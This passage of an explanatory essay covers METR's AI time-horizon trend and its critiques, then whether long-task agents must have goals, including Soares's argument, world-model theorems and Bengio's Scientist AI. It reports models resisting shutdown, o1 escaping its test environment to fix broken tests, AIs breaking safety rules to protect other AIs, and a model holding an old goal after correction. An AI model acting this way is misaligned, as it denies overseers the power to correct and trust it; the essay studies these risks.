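The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would change only if the error depended on the length or difficulty of the task. For example, METR might have had its best experts do the hardest tasks. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take an ordinary expert, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

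If the recorded times are too long only for the longest tasks, growth is slower than it looks. Suppose the best horizon appears to have risen from one hour to 16, which is four doublings. If the true figure is eight hours, the horizon doubled only three times over the same period, and the doubling time was a third longer. The current evidence is good enough to show rapid growth, but not to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of five.

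### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first rise is much easier. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together. A task counts as difficult if even able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it solves difficult tasks. They measured how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models and compared the results with the times humans took.

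Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty barely changed between about two and 30 minutes. In that range, a small improvement in a model could make its time horizon several times longer. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend to fit this flat stretch, and by all 12 of their measures it predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed.

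The finding therefore mostly affects how we should read progress in the GPT-4 era, not the broad trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. When they plotted their direct estimates of each model's ability on a suitable scale, the result almost exactly matched METR's chart. They suggest that METR's method may have been measuring general ability on these tasks, which isn't quite the same as the length of task a model can do.

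The relationship between time and difficulty could also change again beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. If they are much more difficult, horizons will stall even as models improve. In some other kinds of work, human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study of video understanding, in which the time people needed had little to do with whether AI succeeded.

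### Tasks that take weeks or months

Cotra doubts that the time horizon still makes sense for projects that take a person several weeks. Debugging a single failed test is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month's work on an online shop can be divided more easily, with one person building the checkout while another builds the stock control. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

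If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might also be able to contribute to projects of any size. Some copies would plan and others would carry out the parts, using written records instead of a shared memory. The 16 agents that built the C compiler worked somewhat like this, though without a planner. Cotra thinks the approach probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and don't tire of the work, so they can write far more documentation than a human team would.

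She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure such projects by how long they would take a large team. A project that a team could finish in a week would count as a week long, even if it would take one person a year. This would better reflect the part of the work that people can't divide among themselves, but it would be even harder to measure, since METR would have to hire a team for each attempt.

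### Results on real work

Agents do worse on real requests than METR's horizons might suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes as delegated research work. METR's February curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 70% on three-hour tasks, even though agents were much better by October. The models come from different companies, but that is unlikely to explain why the newer agents did worse.

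Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background, use tools and meet Epoch AI's standards for its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. A later round added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, even though the two newly added models lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

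One reason for the gap is the choice of tasks. METR uses self-contained tasks whose results a program can check, and these are also the easiest tasks to train on. In follow-up studies, it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a single figure for "AI" would mean little. OpenAI describes its agents' performance in research as uneven too.

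People also expect more from real work than a passing score. In METR's follow-up work, agents succeeded much less often when METR judged their results as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program. Small omissions, such as missing documentation, add up quickly if the work has to be complete. Suppose a report has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet 65% of them on average, but all ten only about 1% of the time if the failures are independent. So Epoch AI's 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work was ready to use.

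Unstated context affects the human times as well as the agent's chance of success. METR times people who are new to a project, like new hires or freelancers. Suppose a task takes such a person 12 hours, but an employee who knows the project could do it in three. METR would count it as a 12-hour task, even though the employee would call it a three-hour one. Without the employee's knowledge, Opus 4.6 would be in the newcomer's position and have about a 50% chance of success. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone familiar with the work, this difference could explain most of the gap with its 46%. Better documentation could then help agents as much as a better model would.

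Finally, people may delegate harder work as agents improve, which can lower the overall success rate. In an invented example, agents succeed at 50% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones in March, when 80% of requests are easy, so their overall success rate is 42%. By October, they succeed at 70% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, but only 20% of requests are easy. The overall rate has fallen to 38%, although the agents have improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds.

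The bias can also go the other way if people learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but the agents' real improvement could have been larger or smaller. A company could separate improvement in the agents from changes in what people request by saving a random sample of requests, with the files as they were at the time, and having each new model attempt them.

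## Whether long tasks require an AI to have goals

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can finish, but not whether the agent has goals of its own. An agent with its own goals may have a reason to carry on when people try to correct or stop it. Researchers have argued for years about whether an AI could be highly capable without having goals, and long tasks are the hardest case.

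### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the group had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them, and the driver decides whether to follow one. He thought much more powerful AI could work the same way.

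A tool version of the storm agent would suggest a seat for each passenger and wait for a clerk to book it. If the clerk spent one minute on each of 3,000 calls, the job would take 50 hours. A clerk who approved every suggestion without reading it would be much faster but would no longer be a check on the AI.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would be slower than agents and also less intelligent, because learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to study, when to look something up and how long to think. A system trained to act can get better at making these choices, so people who use agents would outcompete those who use tools.

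The shift from line completion to coding agents supports the economic half of this argument. The claim about intelligence is less certain, since Pachocki attributes most of current systems' intelligence to prediction on a fixed body of data. Both claims are about which systems people will build, so they don't settle whether those systems must have goals.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool might recommend that it be allowed to act. When someone asks for the best plan, the tool will consider all the resources that person has, and the most powerful may be the tool itself. For the storm, the best plan could well be to connect the tool to the booking system and let it act. The tool can recommend this without any desire to act. The clerk can refuse, but might not with 400 passengers stranded.

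### Predictors that imitate agents

Astral Codex Ten explains that before language models, writers on AI safety mostly imagined three kinds of AI: agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out an order and then wait for the next, and oracles that answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, which can produce characters with goals without sharing those goals.

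The same physical laws govern a person running for a train and a rock rolling down a hill, but the laws don't have the person's goal of catching the train. Similarly, a model that continues the transcript of a phone call can write the lines of both a customer who wants a refund and a clerk who wants to refuse it, and it would be odd to conclude that the model has both goals.

Janus's account applies only to the extent that training on prediction hasn't given the model aims beyond predicting. It also fits a pretrained model better than an agent that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning. A character's goals can have real effects whether or not the model shares them. For example, if a harness connects the simulated clerk to a live database and the clerk refuses a refund, the customer doesn't get the money.

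*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might use a powerful predictor safely. The user describes a situation in which someone would produce a useful text, such as a paper that solves a hard research problem, and the model predicts that text. The danger is that the most likely author of such a text may be another AI.

Suppose the predictor initially gives a 1% chance that a superhuman AI wrote the paper, but such an AI is 100 times as likely as a person to write one this good. The chance that an AI wrote it is then about 50%:

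(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.50

If that AI had its own goals, an accurate prediction of its paper would include anything it wrote to advance them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest describing situations in which the author is probably human. Such situations become harder to describe as people ask for work further beyond human ability, and harder still now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

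Predictions can also influence what they predict. A forecast that a flight will fill up may make passengers rush to book it. If training rewards a predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts, the predictor may learn to favor forecasts that make themselves come true, which is a way of acting on the world.

### Soares's argument from obstacles

By 2023, some people took the apparent lack of desires in language models as evidence against earlier warnings about AI with goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called, replied that the models also couldn't do long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. The argument that Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, gives has three premises:

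1. Long tasks in a large and complicated world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To overcome them, a system has to keep steering back towards the same target. If each obstacle sent it after a different target, it wouldn't reliably reach the original one.
3. A system that reliably brings about an outcome, from many starting points and despite many obstacles, wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense".

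So an AI that can reliably do such tasks wants something in this sense. Soares makes no claim about feelings or about how the AI works inside. His example, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has a little of it, because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

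The premise about obstacles is true of many long tasks but not all. The million-step Tower of Hanoi had no surprises, and each call to the model was given only the current position. Tasks involving a storm, a shop or a research project are different, because other people and events keep changing the situation.

The more obstacles a task has, the more an agent needs to steer back to its target, because a small chance of losing the target at each obstacle adds up, just as small error rates do. After a single failure to return, the vending agent reported its daily fee to the FBI.

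Some statistical evidence also comes from *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which proposes that long tasks depend on simpler abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, the software repair test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because better models tend to do better at almost everything, and three other simple tests also had correlations above 0.8.

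Steering can be very simple when the possible obstacles are known in advance. The fixed-rule program that beat four of five AI agents at managing vending machines ordered more stock when needed, which is a kind of steering. But it could handle only problems its programmers had anticipated, while Soares is concerned with systems that can handle new ones.

The last premise is a definition, so the dispute is about what follows from it. An AI could want something in Soares's sense without being dangerous. Whether it is dangerous depends on where the steering happens, what the steering aims at, and how the system treats people who get in its way.

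### Where the steering happens

Suppose a harness stores the goal "get every passenger home" and, after each setback, prompts a model for the next step towards it. If someone replaces that goal with "keep hotel costs down", the same model will work towards the new goal with no change to its parameters. The lasting goal is stored in the harness, and the model works out how to achieve it.

The combined system still steers reliably towards an outcome, so this doesn't refute Soares. But it matters for safety, because a goal in a model's parameters is harder for a person to read or change than one written in a line of text.

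Current agents are steered only partly by their prompts. In the trading simulation, one model kept following its old goal after Menon and colleagues had reversed it in the prompt, so the model was also being steered by its history. Reinforcement learning on long tasks also rewards persistence directly, which should make more of the steering come from the model itself.

A person can also steer the task by choosing a new plan after each setback. This works only while the person understands the options well enough to choose between them. If the AI proposes every plan and the person always accepts, the person's approval doesn't affect what the AI does.

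### Whether the goal is the assigned one

Soares also claims, with less support, that a system that does well in training need not want what it was trained to achieve. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but we came to want good food, warmth and friends, and pursuing these used to have roughly the same result. The invention of birth control made it clear that reproduction itself had never been the goal.

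The same could happen to an agent, because training can distinguish between two goals only when they lead to different actions. Suppose an agent learns to rebook passengers in simulations where the only way to get someone off the waiting list is to find them a seat. An agent whose goal is to get people home would act the same way, and get the same scores, as one whose goal is to empty the list. The difference would appear only when the agent was allowed to delete names.

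It is hard to tell from recent incidents how often AIs pursue goals other than their assigned tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as they become more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was still pursuing its assigned task, so the case is evidence of persistence and only weak evidence of a different goal. The same is true of most of the hacking incidents.

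Behaviour that doesn't help with the task is better evidence. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs, and suggests that models may pick up such drives from pretraining on human writing. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), also describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These cases make Soares's claim more plausible but don't show that long tasks caused the behaviour. If the drives come from imitating people, a model could acquire them without learning to do long tasks.

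### Whether an agent would resist correction

Soares concludes that an AI trained to overcome obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. This inference is reasonable if the agent's only goal is to finish the task, because it can't do so once it has been shut down.

In a review published with the post, however, a reader suggests that an AI could also want to act with integrity, and that this could outweigh the task when the two conflict. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent, accepting a shutdown is worth 0.9, and resisting gives it an 80% chance of finishing. The agent accepts, because resisting is worth only 0.8. But if the next task is worth 10, resisting is worth 8, so the agent resists. For this solution to be reliable, the agent has to value accepting correction more than finishing any task.

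The reviewer also suggests that developers might train the desire to finish a task so that it never makes turning against people seem attractive, or that they could avoid building AIs that carry out long tasks on their own. The reviewer criticises Soares for not discussing any of these options.

The evidence suggests that models tend to resist being stopped, but not inevitably. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models resisted shutdown while their objectives were unfinished. But permission to give up was enough to stop the Anthropic research model in replays of its impossible hacking exercise, although stopping an agent partway through a task it could still complete is a harder test.

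### What a capable agent must know

Whatever an agent wants, it needs some knowledge of how the world responds to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out an approximate model of its environment.

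The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. It also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach any state from any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and later another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

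The proof works by giving the agent revealing choices. Suppose a seat request succeeds 70% of the time, and we want to find that rate.

1. We give the agent a goal that involves 100 seat requests and can be met in two ways. It can start with action A and get at most k successes, or start with action B and get more than k.
2. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, so a good agent picks the more likely one.
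3. We repeat the question with different values of k. When k is 50, more than k successes is the better bet, so the agent chooses B. When k is 90, it chooses A.
4. The agent switches at about k = 70, which reveals that the success rate is about 70%.

Nobody has to look inside the agent or ask it for the probability. If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

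For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a δ of 10%, the possible error is 7.5 percentage points when n is 101 and 2.4 points when n is 1,001. An agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain a more accurate model. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance, the possible error at n = 1,001 is about 0.15 points, which is larger than the chance itself, so the agent could be completely unaware of a rare disaster and still satisfy the theorem.

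Richens and colleagues also proved that the result depends on planning ahead. An agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The method still worked when the agent failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover, as long as the agent's average performance was good.

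*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and it may see only part of its environment, provided that δ is below one half. The extension defines goals by the true state of the world, so, oddly, an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent has to be quick, because the proof lets it wander at random for as long as it needs.

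Both versions of the theorem assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes actions with permanent effects, such as giving away the last seat on tonight's flight. Real agents also work in a world that is far too large and changeable to fit the other assumptions. The theorem is therefore best read as a strong reason to expect capable agents to contain predictive models, not as proof that any particular agent contains one.

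### Why a world model doesn't imply a goal

The theorem shows that a capable agent must contain a predictive model, but it doesn't show the converse, that any system with a predictive model must be an agent. A weather service can forecast a storm without having any goal for the weather, and a perfect model of an airline could be used equally well to strand passengers or to get them home. To act on its predictions, a system also needs a goal and some way to choose actions that serve it.

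The theorem also does not show that a capable agent has a goal of its own. The agents it describes pursue whatever goal they are given, and they are given a new one each time. Such an agent wants each goal, in Soares's sense, while working towards it, but the theorem does not require it to keep that goal when it receives the next. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

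So although acting well over many steps requires prediction, a system can predict without acting. A system could therefore understand the world very well and have no goals, and some researchers are trying to build one.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is leading the main attempt to build an AI that explains the world without acting in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed this system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents and research how to make more advanced AI safe. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists.

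The core of the design is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Three features are meant to keep the Predictor free of goals or limit the harm its answers can do.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue human text, including text by people who lie or want power. LawZero instead plans to use contextualized data, labeling each piece either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that someone said. For example, "The 17:10 is on time" would become "a clerk wrote at 14:05 that the 17:10 is on time". The Predictor would still have to estimate from all the evidence whether the flight really is on time. It can therefore learn why people say things without learning to say them itself.

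Consequence-invariant training must never depend on what happens after someone uses the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a World Cup footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make it true. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, so training does not reward it for influencing the future. The design treats releasing an answer as an intervention, as the remedy in the two-box example does, which lets the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers.

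The software around the Predictor includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the software has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the software withholds the answer.

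The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues supports the design with a theorem. It considers Predictors that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we picked Predictors at random before training and grouped them by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The inequality follows from their assumptions, but nobody has measured either number, so the case for the design's safety depends on these informal arguments.

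### Objections to Scientist AI

A network might still learn to pursue a hidden goal that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would have to give a consistent pattern of false answers to achieve such a goal, which would raise its training loss. The system also has to express its reasoning as statements whose probabilities people can check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

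Using a prediction model for a long task can create a system that has goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continually giving it the results. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. A storm agent built this way would estimate how likely each possible action was to get everyone home, then take the one with the best chance. After every setback it would again choose actions toward the same goal, so the whole system would want that goal in Soares's sense.

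The advantage is that the goal would be in software that people can read and change. But the 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, and explicitly excludes both agents built on top of it and harm from honest mistakes. An agent can make those mistakes worse by searching for the best option. Suppose 100 actions all have a 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The action that looks best will appear to have about a 75% chance. Similarly, an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow could find those whose danger the Predictor has underestimated.

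Gwern's argument also applies, because consequence-invariance rules out reinforcement learning on the results of the Predictor's answers. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new Predictor, but they may not choose between versions by how well each version's answers worked out. A company that gave in to pressure to release the version its customers liked best would break this rule. The Predictor also can't start from an existing language model, so LawZero can't build directly on the pretraining that other developers have paid for.

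Using Scientist AI to supervise other agents avoids some of these drawbacks. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor estimates what could go wrong. The paper recommends combining this supervision with independent checks and controls on the rest of the system. The Predictor would have to be very accurate, because if it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt a 3,000-action job about 30 times.

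So far, the design is more developed in theory than in practice. The 2026 paper describes what the data-labelling process must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's core components at scale.
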